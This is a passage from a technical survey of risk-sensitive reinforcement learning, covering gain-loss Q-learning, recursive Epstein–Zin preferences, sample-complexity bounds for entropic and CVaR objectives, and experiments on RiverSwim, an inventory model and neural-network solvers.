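The researchers fitted three models to each subject's choices: ordinary Q-learning, a version that transforms only the reward, and a version that transforms the whole error. Both transformations were power functions, with separate scales and exponents for gains and losses. The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Transforming the reward lowered the criterion by 23.10 relative to ordinary Q-learning, and transforming the error lowered it by 500.14. The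 paper doesn't say whether these are totals or averages. If they are totals, the second improvement is about 17 points per subject, which is still substantial.

For most subjects, the fitted function was concave for positive errors and convex for negative ones. This matches prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. A power function with an exponent below 1 has infinite slope at zero, so Shen and colleagues replaced it with a straight line near zero. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) instead shift the power function slightly to keep its slope finite and positive at the reference point. They use the learning model in reverse to infer an agent's attitude to risk from its behaviour.

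The fitted model also used a constant learning rate, whereas the convergence theorem requires one that shrinks over time. The better fit is evidence that people update in this way, but it doesn't show that their estimates had converged.

During the game, a brain scanner recorded blood-oxygen signals, an indirect measure of neural activity. The transformed model's errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward. The model's Q-values correlated negatively with activity in the anterior insula, striatum and cingulate cortex. The Q-values from ordinary Q-learning predicted no activity, even at a lenient threshold.

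The result for the Q-values is more informative than the result for the errors. The errors correlated with the rewards at above 0.7, so the researchers left rewards out of the analysis, and the striatal signal may simply reflect reward. The game also had no random transitions, so it tested attitudes to random rewards but not to an uncertain next state.

### From gain-loss learning to recursive preferences

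Alan Beggs argues in *Reference Points and Learning* (discussion paper, 2015; journal article, 2021) that this kind of learning could explain why people have recursive preferences. The agent treats its estimate of future value as a reference point and revises it after gains and losses until the gains and losses balance. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or try to maximise a recursive objective.

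Beggs allows a more general function Ψ(x, μ), the gain from receiving x when the reference point is μ. For a fixed policy, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + η Ψ( γV(s′), V(s) − u )

Setting Ψ = f(x − μ) gives the rule of Shen and colleagues. Setting Ψ = U(x) − U(μ) gives the ordinary certainty equivalent U⁻¹(E[U]), including the power form, so the agent can learn these certainty equivalents from single transitions too. Doubling the weight on negative values of U(x) − U(μ) gives Gul's disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes below the certainty equivalent.

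All of these belong to the Chew–Dekel class, whose certainty equivalents solve an equation linear in the probabilities. Beggs points out that the class excludes rank-dependent preferences, which weight an outcome by its position in the ranking. CVaR is rank-dependent, so this rule can't learn it.

The two versions prove different amounts:

| Version | Gain-loss function | Aggregator | Convergence |
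|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | f(x − μ) | additive | global |
| 2015 | general Ψ | additive | local |
| 2021 | general Ψ | additive | global if the Bellman operator is a contraction |
| Both | general Ψ | general W | local |

Global convergence means the estimates reach the solution with probability 1 from any start. Local convergence means they do so with probability close to 1 if they start close enough to the solution. In the 2021 version, the local result also requires small initial steps.

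The 2021 version extends the global result to Q-learning, provided that the probability of choosing each action never falls below a fixed minimum. An agent that explores in this way learns the right values but still sometimes takes a wrong action. Beggs also assumes that every policy eventually visits all states, which excludes problems with traps, such as the safe-or-risky one.

Beggs says that the resulting preferences are generally time-inconsistent when rewards are random. This seems wrong for the f(x − μ) rule if time consistency means, as defined earlier, that the rest of a plan must remain optimal at every stage. Once the reward and s′ are known, a better continuation from s′ always raises f(u + γV(s′) − V(s)), so the agent wants the same continuation before and after the transition. Shen and colleagues allow random rewards and state that the Bellman solution is optimal for the recursive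 objective.

### What "Epstein–Zin" covers here

Beggs uses "Epstein–Zin" for recursive preferences with any aggregator and any Chew–Dekel certainty equivalent. The global results cover only additive aggregators, W = u + γM, so they don't directly apply to the Epstein–Zin recursion of the earlier sections, which combines the CES aggregator with the power certainty equivalent.

The first obstacle is Beggs's main sufficient condition, that adding k to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by at most k. The power form fails this condition, since adding 10 to both outcomes of the coin raises its certainty equivalent at α = 2 by 10.145. The second obstacle is that, for general aggregators, the local theorem also requires the slope of W in future value to stay below some number less than 1. Beggs notes that the CES form meets this condition if its exponent is above 1, but that exponent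 is p = 1 − 1/ψ, which is below 1 for every positive ψ. An agent with an exponent above 1 would prefer uneven consumption over time to smooth consumption.

A change of variable that Beggs doesn't use removes both obstacles in some cases. In terms of w = v^p, the recursion for a fixed policy is additive, and it is a contraction if q = (1−α)/p is above 1, as the section on the Epstein–Zin equation showed. The matching gain-loss function is Ψ(x, μ) = x^q − μ^q. If q is above 1 and rewards lie between two positive constants, Beggs's global theorem applies once the power function is extended along straight lines where its argument could become zero or negative. This covers agents with ψ below 1 and α above 1/ψ, such as ψ = 0.5 and α = 5.

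For q between 0 and 1, the update for z = E[v(s′)^(1−α)] from the previous section has a contraction factor of γ^q, so the standard Q-learning proof applies. Neither argument works for negative q, which occurs when α and ψ are both above 1 or both below 1.

### Does the method separate risk from time?

A modeller who chooses both the reward function and f can set the attitude to risk separately from ψ. Without uncertainty, the errors at the resting point are all zero, so f has no effect and the agent values a stream by its ordinary discounted sum. The curvature of the reward in consumption then determines ψ, and f changes only the attitude to risk.

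The numbers 1 and 2 can test this again. In the table, the gamble is a fair coin that fixes consumption at 1 or 2 for ever. The certain stream gives 1 today and 2 on every later date, with γ = 0.5. Both values are in units of constant consumption:

| Reward from consuming c | ψ | Weight on losses | Gamble | Certain stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √c | 2 | 1 | 1.457 | 1.457 |
| √c | 2 | 2 | 1.295 | 1.457 |
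| −1/c | 0.5 | 1.194 | 1.295 | 1.333 |

The first two rows change only the attitude to risk, and the last two change only the attitude to time. But risk aversion depends on the curvature of the reward as well as on f, so when ψ falls to 0.5, keeping the gamble's value at 1.295 requires a smaller loss weight. In the Epstein–Zin recursion, by contrast, α alone sets the gamble's value.

The discount factor can also affect how risk-averse the agent is. If f(x) = 1 − exp(−kx) with a fixed k, the resting point has θ = γk, so a more patient agent is also slightly more risk-averse. The kinked f avoids this because its certainty equivalent scales with the stakes.

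For the same reason, a kinked agent doesn't care whether it hears the whole result of a gamble early or late, but it does care whether it hears the result all at once or in parts. Suppose it wins a prize of 1 if two fair coins both land heads, and losses count double. Without discounting, the gamble is worth 1/7, or 0.143, if the agent sees both coins together, and 1/9, or 0.111, if it sees them one at a time. The second value is lower because the agent can be disappointed at either step, and the extra weight on losses applies each time. An entropic agent without discounting would value the gamble the same either way.

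## How much data does learning need?

In the worst case, the number of samples an entropic agent needs grows exponentially with θ/(1−γ). An agent that has to estimate the transition probabilities must measure how often rare bad transitions happen, because those transitions can dominate the average of exp(−θV). Value iteration is given these probabilities, and risk aversion doesn't slow it. Upper and lower bounds on the number of samples now differ only by polynomial factors.

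### A failure too rare to see

Suppose an action pays nothing now and leads to one of two permanent states. The good state pays 1 at every step, so it is worth 1/(1−γ), and the bad state pays 0. If the bad state has probability b, the entropic value of the action is

Q = −(γ/θ) ln h, where h = b + (1−b) e^(−θ/(1−γ))

Mortensen and Talebi derive their lower bounds from this problem. At γ = 0.9 and θ = 1, the good state is worth 10, and e^(−10) is about 1 in 22,000. If the probability of failure, b, is also 1 in 22,000, h is twice as large as it would be at b = 0, and Q falls from 9 to 8.38. The expected discounted reward falls by only 0.0004.

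If an agent tries the action 10,000 times and uses the observed failure rate as its estimate of b, it has a 64 percent chance of seeing no failures and estimating Q at 9.00. If it sees one failure, it estimates 7.95. No number of failures would give an estimate near 8.38. A risk-neutral agent with the same data is off by less than 0.001 whether it sees zero failures or one.

The table shows roughly how many tries each agent needs for a standard error of 0.1 in Q:

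| Chance of failure | Q, risk-neutral | Tries | Q, entropic (θ = 1) | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4.50 | 2,025 | 0.62 | 81 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.91 | 80 | 4.14 | 7,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.00 | 1 | 7.95 | 383,000 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 9.00 | 1 | 8.38 | 446,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.00 | 1 | 8.98 | 37,600 |

For a fair coin, the entropic agent needs less data than the risk-neutral one, because its Q depends almost entirely on ln b and a 10 percent error in b changes Q by only 0.09. Learning becomes harder when failures are rare enough to be hard to count but still common enough to affect Q.

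A risk-neutral agent has the most trouble when the true odds are even, whereas an entropic agent has the most trouble when the tilted odds (the pessimistic odds from the section on value iteration) are even, which happens here at b ≈ e^(−θ/(1−γ)). A risk-seeking agent has the mirror-image problem with rare good transitions, and every bound below for the entropic recursion holds for this agent with |θ| in place of θ.

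### Learning from a simulator

The cleanest results assume a generative model, which lets the agent sample any state and action as often as it likes and so removes the problem of exploration. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent must succeed with probability at least 1−δ. Success means either that the learned Q is within ε of the true Q for every state and action (value learning) or that the agent's policy is within ε of optimal from every state (policy learning).

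Mortensen and Talebi analyse a version of the plug-in method called MB-RS-QVI, which draws N next states for each of the SA state-action pairs and runs entropic value iteration on the estimated model. It returns the final Q-function and its greedy policy. In 2025 they proved an upper bound on the total number of samples this algorithm needs and a lower bound that holds for every algorithm, but the exponents in the two bounds differed.

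Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, keep the algorithm and improve the analysis. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, writes κ for θ/(1−γ), and assumes a small ε:

| Bound | Value learning | Policy learning |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, 2025 | SA e^(2κ) / (ε²θ²(1−γ)²) | the same times min{S, 1/(1−γ)²} |
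| Upper, October 2026 | SA e^κ / (ε²θ²(1−γ)²) | the same times min{S, 1/(1−γ)²} |
| Lower, any algorithm | SA e^κ / (ε²θ²) | SA e^κ / (ε²θ²) |
| Risk-neutral, upper and lower | SA / (ε²(1−γ)³) | SA / (ε²(1−γ)³) |

The risk-neutral rate goes back to work by Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen in 2013. It grows only as a power of 1/(1−γ), whereas the entropic rate is exponential:

| θ | γ | e^κ | e^(2κ) |
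|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 1 | 0.9 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 7.2 × 10⁸⁶ |

For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, θ = 1, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the 2025 theorem requires more than 2 × 10¹⁶ samples and the new one about 2 × 10¹³. The new theorem's larger constant reduces the improvement from a factor of 22,000 to a factor of more than a thousand. Without constants and logarithms, the lower bound for this problem is about 10⁹ and the risk-neutral rate is 5 × 10⁷. So the new theorem has the right exponent but is still a poor guide to how much data to collect.

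### How the upper bound lost half its exponent

Both upper bounds start from the contraction. Let T̂ be the Bellman operator of the estimated model and Q̂ its fixed point. Then

‖Q̂ − Q*‖ ≤ ‖T̂Q̂ − T̂Q*‖ + ‖T̂Q* − TQ*‖ ≤ γ‖Q̂ − Q*‖ + ‖T̂Q* − TQ*‖

so the final error is at most 1/(1−γ) times the error from applying the estimated operator once to the true Q*. (The published proofs hold the optimal policy fixed at this step, which rules out estimates that are too low but not ones that are too high. Keeping the maximum over actions covers both at no extra cost.)

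For each state and action, the one-step error is

(γ/θ) |ln ĥ − ln h|

where h is the true average of exp(−θV*) over next states and ĥ is the sample average. The quantities being averaged lie between e^(−κ) and 1.

The 2025 proof multiplies two worst-case bounds. First, the logarithm has a slope of up to e^κ on that range, so it can magnify an error in h by that factor. Second, Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the samples, so it bounds the error in ĥ as if the samples were as spread out as possible. Offsetting a factor of e^κ in the error requires e^{2κ} times as many samples.

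These two worst cases can't happen together. The slope is near e^κ only if h is near its minimum, and then almost every sample must be near the minimum too, which leaves little room for spread. Bahrami and colleagues make use of this with Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, and with the Bhatia–Davis inequality, by which the variance is at most (1−h)(h−e^(−κ)). Dividing by h² gives the relative variance, which is never more than

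¼ (e^κ + e^(−κ) − 2)

At κ = 10 this is about 5,500, which the two-state problem attains at its hardest point. The number of samples needed now grows as e^κ, because the relevant error is the error in h relative to h.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, had already used the same variance bound for problems with a fixed number of steps. They also interpret the relative variance as the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the tilted probabilities are from the true ones. The agent samples from the true probabilities but needs an average that depends on the tilted ones, so learning requires more data when the two differ more.

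Learning a policy takes more samples than learning values because a greedy policy can lose up to 2γ/(1−γ) times the error in the values. The agent can offset this by estimating the values more accurately, which multiplies the number of samples by about 1/(1−γ)². Alternatively, one can require accurate values for every deterministic policy at once. There are A^S such policies, and the logarithm of that number contributes the factor S. The theorem's bound is the smaller of the two sample sizes.

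### Why every algorithm faces the exponential

For the lower bound, Mortensen and Talebi take two versions of the two-state problem whose failure probabilities differ slightly. They choose the difference so that the two Q-values are more than 2ε apart, and no single answer can then be within ε of both. An algorithm that is usually right must therefore use samples to tell the two versions apart.

Telling apart two failure rates that differ by d takes about b(1−b)/d² samples. To separate the Q-values by 2ε, d must be about 2εθh/γ when κ is large. The number of samples is then about

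γ² b(1−b) / (4ε²θ²h²)

which contains the same relative variance as the upper bound and peaks at the same b. The samples for one state-action pair carry no information about any other pair, so the algorithm has to repeat the work for a number of pairs proportional to SA. For policy learning, the construction adds a known action, and the agent has to decide whether the uncertain action is better.

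The bound applies to every learning algorithm that draws samples from a simulator, including the Q-learning methods in the earlier sections, so part of the very large factor in Thoppe and colleagues' convergence rate is unavoidable. The theorem requires a small ε, below about 0.022 when γ = 0.9 and θ = 1.

As originally stated, the lower bound is also uninformative when θ is at most (1−γ) ln 3, or 0.11 at γ = 0.9. A later paper by the same group, on learning from fixed datasets, notes that a better choice of b replaces e^κ with e^κ + e^(−κ) − 2. This version stays informative for small θ and tends to SA/(ε²(1−γ)²) as θ goes to zero. This limit is a factor of 1/(1−γ) below the known risk-neutral rate, while the upper bound of Bahrami and colleagues is a factor of 1/(1−γ) above it in the same limit. Both bounds are therefore too loose, at least near θ = 0.

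For general θ, the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for value learning is 1/(1−γ)². The gap arises because the upper-bound proof allows a full-size error at every step, and these errors add up over time, while the lower-bound problem has only one uncertain transition, so errors don't accumulate. In the risk-neutral case, researchers closed the gap by raising the lower bound with a harder example, in which the agent can stay in an uncertain state for many steps, and lowering the upper bound with a proof that tracks how the variance of the return builds up along a path. According to Mortensen and Talebi, the harder example has no closed-form solution under entropic risk, and the variance argument requires rewards to be additive.

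### Not every problem is this hard

All of these are worst-case bounds over every MDP with S states, A actions and discount factor γ. The hard examples combine a permanent difference between outcomes, worth nearly 1/(1−γ), with a failure rate close to e^(−κ).

Only differences between next-state values affect |ln ĥ − ln h|, so if the values of the possible next states differ by at most g for every state and action, the proof of the upper bound works with e^(θg) in place of e^κ. At θ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is about 150 instead of 10⁴³ for an agent that can recover from any mistake while losing at most 5 units of value. The exponential data requirement therefore comes from traps, which also caused the extreme caution of patient agents in the section on discounting. But a learner that has never met a trap can't be sure that there are none.

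### Which certainty equivalents can be learned at all

Each member of the wider family of optimized certainty equivalents is the supremum over η of η + E[U(X − η)] for some utility U. Mortensen and Talebi prove that the recursion is learnable from a finite number of samples if U is finite everywhere. If U takes the value minus infinity anywhere, no sample size works for all MDPs, unless U(t) = t for all t ≥ 0, in which case the certainty equivalent is just the expectation.

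The clearest example of an unlearnable criterion is the worst possible outcome, which corresponds to a U that is zero for gains and minus infinity for losses. In the two-state problem, the action is worth γ/(1−γ) if failure is impossible and 0 if failure has any positive probability, however small. If failure is impossible, an algorithm that draws N samples always gets N successes, and it must usually return γ/(1−γ) to be reliable. If failure has probability b > 0, the algorithm draws the same data with probability (1−b)^N and then returns the same answer, which is now wrong.

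To be wrong less than 5 percent of the time, the algorithm needs at least 2,300 samples if b is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if b is one in a million. Since b can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every b. This is because the value jumps as b reaches zero, whereas in the entropic recursion it changes very steeply but continuously.

A utility can also be finite for small losses and minus infinity for losses larger than some ξ. Any outcome with positive probability then limits η to at most ξ above that outcome, so the value still jumps when a failure becomes possible. As b goes to zero, the size of the jump before discounting is

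1/(1−γ) − ξ − U(1/(1−γ) − ξ)

which is positive for a patient enough agent, except in the trivial case above. (The May 2026 text of Mortensen and Talebi leaves out the last term, but the conclusion stands.) The same example rules out learning under the static objective, because with a single uncertain transition the two objectives agree.

For utilities that are finite everywhere, the cost depends mainly on U(−1/(1−γ)), the utility of a loss as large as the whole range of values. The general bound for value learning is

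SA U(−1/(1−γ))² / (ε²(1−γ)²)

and policy learning costs a further 1/(1−γ)². The proof resembles the 2025 entropic one, except that the best η depends on the data. Mortensen and Talebi handle this by checking a fine grid of possible η.

For the entropic utility, this reproduces the old exponent 2κ, with an extra factor of κ from a logarithm. For CVaR at level τ, the utility is t/τ for losses and 0 for gains, so the cost is only polynomial. The bounds for policy learning under CVaR are:

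| Bound | Rate |
|---|---|
| Upper, general theory | SA / (ε²(1−γ)⁶τ²) |
| Upper, specific to CVaR | SA / (ε²(1−γ)⁴τ²) |
| Lower, older | (1−γτ) SA / (ε²(1−γ)⁴τ) |
| Lower, newer | SA / (ε²(1−γ)²τ²) |

Deng, Khan and Zou proved the CVaR-specific upper bound and the older lower bound in 2025. The newer lower bound, from Mortensen and Talebi, is stronger only if τ is below roughly (1−γ)², or about 0.01 at γ = 0.9. Together, the lower bounds show that the upper bound has the right power of 1/(1−γ) for fixed τ and of τ for fixed γ.

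CVaR takes less data to learn because it can multiply the probability of a failure by at most 1/τ. In the two-state problem with b at 1 in 22,000 and τ = 0.05, the effective chance of failure is about 1 in 1,100, so missing the failure altogether causes an error of 0.008 in Q, compared with 0.62 for the entropic agent at θ = 1. As τ goes to zero, CVaR approaches the worst outcome and its sample complexity goes to infinity.

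### What carries over to Epstein–Zin

The power certainty equivalent isn't an optimized certainty equivalent, so none of these theorems covers the general Epstein–Zin recursion. But the improved entropic proof adapts to it if rewards are known and lie between two positive constants with ratio R.

The plug-in method now estimates E[v^(1−α)] from samples. The values of v^(1−α) differ by a factor of at most R^|α−1|, which takes the place of e^κ in the bound on the relative variance. The Thompson contraction, with factor λ, replaces the sup-norm contraction. To bring the error in ln v below ε in every state, the number of samples for each state-action pair is then of the order

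[λ/(1−λ)]² R^|α−1| / ((α−1)²ε²)

up to logarithms. At ψ = 1, where the recursion is entropic in ln v, this agrees with the bound of Bahrami and colleagues.

The upper bound on the data needed grows exponentially with risk aversion α but not with 1/(1−γ), because Epstein–Zin values stay within the range of rewards however patient the agent is. With rewards from 1 to 2 and α = 5, the exponential factor is only 16. With rewards from 1 to 10, it is 10⁴ at α = 5 and 10⁹ at α = 10. Since this is an upper bound, some of these problems may need much less data.

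If α is above 1 and a next state can be worth zero, the certainty equivalent drops to zero as soon as that state has any chance of occurring, so the method fails for the same reason as the worst-outcome criterion.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Often an agent can't request samples and has to learn from records of another decision-maker's choices. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study this case in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*. They assume that the records are independent transitions and that each state-action pair appears in proportion to how often that decision-maker visited it.

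What matters is how well the records cover the choices of a good policy. Let d*(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends in a pair, and d_b(s,a) the share of the data that comes from it. The coverage coefficient is

C = max over (s,a) of min{ d*(s,a), 1/S } / d_b(s,a)

Suppose there are ten states and the optimal policy spends 20 percent of its time in a state-action pair that makes up 2 percent of the data. The cap of 1/S reduces the 20 percent to 10 percent, so this pair's ratio is 10/2 = 5. If the data don't include a pair that the optimal policy visits, C is infinite. Pairs that the optimal policy never visits don't affect C, so the data needn't cover every possible policy.

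The algorithm, ERM-VI-LCB, estimates the transition probabilities from the records and runs entropic value iteration with a penalty on each pair that shrinks as the pair's count grows. A pair with no data gets the largest penalty, 1/(1−γ), which reduces its value to zero. With high probability, the estimated values are too low rather than too high, so the agent doesn't choose an action merely because chance in the data made it look better than it is. The penalty doesn't depend on the value function, so the operator remains a contraction with factor γ.

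In theory, the penalties have to be very large. For example, with ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, θ = 1 and δ = 0.05, a state-action pair keeps the maximum penalty until it appears about 600,000 times in the data.

The number of records that the theorem requires, for small ε, and the matching lower bound are:

| Bound | Rate |
|---|---|
| Upper | SC (e^κ + e^(−κ) − 2) / (d_min ε²θ²(1−γ)²) |
| Lower | SC (e^κ + e^(−κ) − 2) / (ε²θ²(1−γ)) |

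The exponential factors match. The lower bound also approaches the known risk-neutral rate, SC/(ε²(1−γ)³), as θ goes to zero. Here ε is the loss averaged over a given distribution of starting states, not the loss from every state.

The upper bound is weak because it depends on d_min, the smallest share of time that the optimal policy spends in any state. The shares add up to 1, so d_min is at most 1/S, and the bound grows at least as fast as S². Bahrami and colleagues describe their bound as optimal in S, which is true only if one ignores d_min. If the optimal policy never visits some state, d_min is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. This happens in the problems where caution helps, such as the safe-or-risky problem with θ = 0.1, where the optimal agent starts in the safe state and never enters the trap.

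The factor 1/d_min comes from the way entropic errors spread. Under expected reward, an error in a state matters in proportion to how often the agent visits that state. The entropic recursion instead weights next states by the tilted probabilities, which can concentrate on states the agent almost never reaches. The proof therefore controls the largest penalty over all states, which introduces the factor. Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether it can be removed.

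The method of Zhang and colleagues, mentioned in the section on learning from single transitions, has an older guarantee for risk-averse agents. With a finite table of states, the guarantee's rate is SC′²e^(2κ)/(ε²θ²(1−γ)⁴). The coefficient C′ requires the data to cover every policy, even under altered transition probabilities, and can be much larger than C. However, the older result also allows function approximation and doesn't involve d_min.

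### Learning by playing episodes

An agent may also have to collect its own data by acting, without being able to jump to a state of its choice. Essakine and Vernade study this for episodes of H steps without discounting, where the recursive and static objectives agree. The agent plays complete episodes until it is confident of having found a policy within ε of the best, and the cost is the number of episodes. (Their β is −θ, so positive values mean risk-seeking.)

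The Entropic-BPI algorithm keeps optimistic estimates of the exponentiated values and follows the policy that is best under them, which leads it to try actions it has little data on. It also computes a bound on how far that policy could be from optimal. It stops when this bound is a small enough fraction of the exponentiated value, because a relative error in the exponentiated value corresponds to an absolute error in the value itself.

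For small ε, the number of episodes is of the order

SAH e^(|θ|G) / (θ²ε²)

and a lower bound matches it up to logarithms. G is the largest total reward possible in one episode. The extra H appears because the transition probabilities may differ at each step, so the agent has H times as many of them to learn. As θ goes to zero, both bounds give the standard risk-neutral rate of SAH³/ε².

In problems with few rewards, G can be far below H, which makes the exponential factor in the bound's G term much smaller. In a game of 100 moves with a single reward of 1 at the end, this factor is e^|θ| instead of e^(100|θ|). But the proof that Essakine and Vernade sketch for the risk-seeking case also contains a term that grows as e^(|θ|H)/ε. The G term dominates only when ε is very small, on the order of e^(−99) in this game at |θ| = 1. At any realistic accuracy, the guarantee therefore still grows exponentially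 with the number of moves. The proof's constants also include e¹³, or about 440,000.

The discounted results don't follow from setting H = 1/(1−γ), because discounting puts a power of γ between the exponentiated value and its average over next states, and an infinite-horizon problem has no last step to work backwards from. Bahrami and colleagues could reuse the variance bound but not the rest of the argument.

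Earlier work on episodes mostly measured regret, the total shortfall from optimal play over K episodes. Fei and colleagues proved the first such bounds in 2020, with an exponent proportional to H². They had converted errors back to the original value scale at every step, which let the exponential factors compound. In 2021 they worked with the exponentiated Bellman equation throughout and brought the exponent down to |θ|H. Hu and Leung improved the polynomial factors in 2023. Essakine and Vernade halve the exponent again:

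| Work | Exponential factor in the regret | At \|θ\| = 0.1 and H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues, 2020 | e^(3\|θ\|H²) | 10⁵² |
| Fei and colleagues, 2021 | e^(\|θ\|H) | 7.4 |
| Hu and Leung, 2023 | e^(\|θ\|H) | 7.4 |
| Essakine and Vernade, 2026 | e^(\|θ\|G/2) | at most 2.7 |

All four bounds grow as the square root of K, so the average shortfall per episode falls as 1/√K. The number of episodes needed to reach a given accuracy is therefore proportional to the square of the exponential factor. The square of the older factor is e^(2|θ|H), the same excess as in the 2025 bound for simulators. The square of the new factor is e^(|θ|G), the rate for finding a good policy.

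## How well do these methods work in experiments?

The methods work well on small problems and on problems with a known model. The evidence is weaker for neural networks that learn from experience. Several versions fail for numerical reasons, and some fixes remove part of the agent's intended risk aversion. Almost all the tests come from the researchers who proposed the method, including the earlier tests of multilevel sampling and total-reward Q-learning, which also used small tables of states.

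### Does the error grow as fast as the bounds allow?

Mortensen and Talebi test MB-RS-QVI, their plug-in method, on a standard problem called RiverSwim. An agent in a row of eight states can move left, which always works, or swim right against a current. The reward is 0.05 for moving left in the leftmost state, 1 for swimming right in the rightmost state, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.95.

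The experiment uses between 10 and 100 sampled next states for each of the 16 state-action pairs, or 160 to 1,600 samples in total. The measure of performance is how far the learned policy falls short of the optimum in its worst state, averaged over 1,000 independent runs for each of θ = 0, 1 and 1.25.

The number of samples needed for a given accuracy rises with θ. The paper describes the increase from θ = 1 to θ = 1.25 as large, but shows the errors only in a plot.

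The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, but the experiment can't test the exponential rate. Raising θ from 1 to 1.25 increases θ/(1−γ) from 20 to 25 and makes the lower bound about 95 times larger, while the amount of data in the experiment varies only tenfold. Because γ is fixed, the experiment also can't separate the effect of θ/(1−γ) from that of θ alone.

RiverSwim is also far from the worst case. For an accuracy of 0.01 at θ = 1, the lower bound is on the order of 10¹⁴ samples, ignoring constants, while the experiment uses at most 1,600. RiverSwim is easier because its bad transitions are not very rare. If the worst next state has probability q, the mean of exp(−θV) is at least q times its maximum, so the relative variance of exp(−θV) is at most 1/q − 1 for every θ. In common versions of RiverSwim, the current carries the swimmer back with a probability of at least 5 percent,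 so the relative variance is at most 19, compared with about 120 million in the worst case at θ/(1−γ) = 20.

The increase that Mortensen and Talebi observed therefore probably occurs because small samples often miss the backward move. When that move has a probability of 5 percent, 60 percent of samples of size ten don't contain it, and its absence matters more to a more risk-averse agent.

### The inventory problem

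QuantEcon's shop, introduced in the section on single transitions, has 21 possible stock levels and 231 feasible combinations of stock and order. Demand is zero with probability 0.7, and each further unit is 0.3 times as likely as the one before. With x for stock, a for the order, d for demand, φ(d) for its probability and π for profit, the Bellman equation is

v(x) = max over a of { −(γ/θ) ln Σ over d of φ(d) exp[ −(θ/γ)( π(x,a,d) + γv(x′) ) ] }

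Value iteration stops when no value changes by more than 0.000001 in a round. It takes 623 rounds at θ/γ = 0.01, 600 at 1 and 583 at 2, so risk aversion doesn't slow it. The contraction bound implies that the result at θ/γ = 1 is within 0.00005 of the exact solution.

The more risk-averse shop orders less and holds less stock, even though stock protects against lost sales. QuantEcon explains that the shop knows its ordering cost in advance, so all the risk comes from revenue. A shop with little stock has low but predictable revenue, while one with plenty of stock is exposed to all the variation in demand.

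A one-period calculation shows the size of this effect. Going from one unit of stock to unlimited stock raises expected revenue from 0.300 to 0.429, but at θ/γ = 1 it raises the certainty equivalent only from 0.210 to 0.240. The extra stock costs the same but helps less than a quarter as much as it would help a risk-neutral shop.

The Q-learning agent doesn't know the demand probabilities. It uses the exponentiated update that Thoppe and colleagues analyse, with a step size of n^(−0.51) at the nth visit to a state-action pair. At first it orders at random, and the share of random orders falls to 1 percent after about 4.6 million steps.

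The algorithm needs 5 million steps to come close to the computed policy. That is an average of about 21,600 visits per state-action pair, or 13,700 years of trading if each step is a day. QuantEcon judges the match from plots of a single run and gives no numerical measure of the remaining error.

This problem should be easy for a risk-averse learner, because its worst outcome, zero demand, happens in 70 percent of periods. By the formula above, the relative variance is at most 0.43. The long learning time probably comes more from exploration and the choice of step sizes than from rare events. The lecture includes no risk-neutral learner for comparison.

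### Neural networks for known models

Peng and Guo use neural networks for problems that are too large for a table. Their algorithm, Certainty Equivalent Learning (CEL), is given the reward and the aggregator, and it can simulate any number of next states from any state and action. It is designed to solve a known model, without trying to limit how much simulated data it uses. The results therefore don't show how many real transitions an agent would need to learn an unknown model.

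The basic version trains three networks in turn:

- The certainty-equivalent network takes a state and an action. With the certainty equivalent written as f⁻¹(E[f(V)]), the network's output is trained so that f of the output matches the average of f(V) over several simulated next states.
- The policy network is trained to choose the action that gives the highest value, according to the certainty-equivalent network.
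- The value network is trained to match the value of that action.

The policy network has to compare actions, including ones that turn out to be poor, and a value network for states alone would need new simulations for every action. Training a separate certainty-equivalent network removes that need. The separate network also avoids the bias from applying f⁻¹ to a small sample average, because its training target is the average of f(V), which is unbiased for a given value network.

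Errors in one network affect the others. To limit this, Peng and Guo compute targets with a slowly changing copy of the certainty-equivalent network, update the policy less often than the other networks, and add noise to the simulated actions. A four-network version learns the mean and the risk deduction separately, for problems where f is strongly curved.

The table gives their main results. Errors are relative unless marked:

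| Problem | Preferences | States, controls | Compared with | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | entropic | 8, 4 | exact solution | value below 10⁻³ |
| Linear control | entropic | 100, 50 | exact solution | value below 10⁻⁴ |
| Growth, special case | entropic | 2, 1 | exact solution | value mostly about 10⁻⁴ or less |
| Growth, general case | entropic | 2, 1 | value iteration on a grid | similar residuals |
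| Business cycle | Epstein–Zin | 3, 2 | Bellman equation | below 10⁻⁴ |
| Portfolio choice | Epstein–Zin, α = 20 | 6, several | Bellman equation | mostly below 10⁻⁴ (absolute) |

In the special growth case, value iteration on a grid has errors between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the networks are usually more accurate, except near the lower end of the capital range.

These errors are small, but the tests cover little of the state space. Peng and Guo vary one state variable at a time and hold the others at their steady state or mean. In the 100-state problem, they plot errors along a single line. They don't report how results vary across training runs, so it isn't clear how often training succeeds.

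For the Epstein–Zin problems, the experiments measure how closely the networks satisfy the Bellman equation and the conditions for an optimal choice. The error in the value can be larger than the error in the Bellman equation. If the Bellman operator has a contraction factor of 0.99, for example, a relative error of 10⁻⁴ in the equation guarantees only that the value is within about 1 percent of the true value. Even that guarantee requires the equation to hold that closely in every state.

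### What the exact benchmarks test

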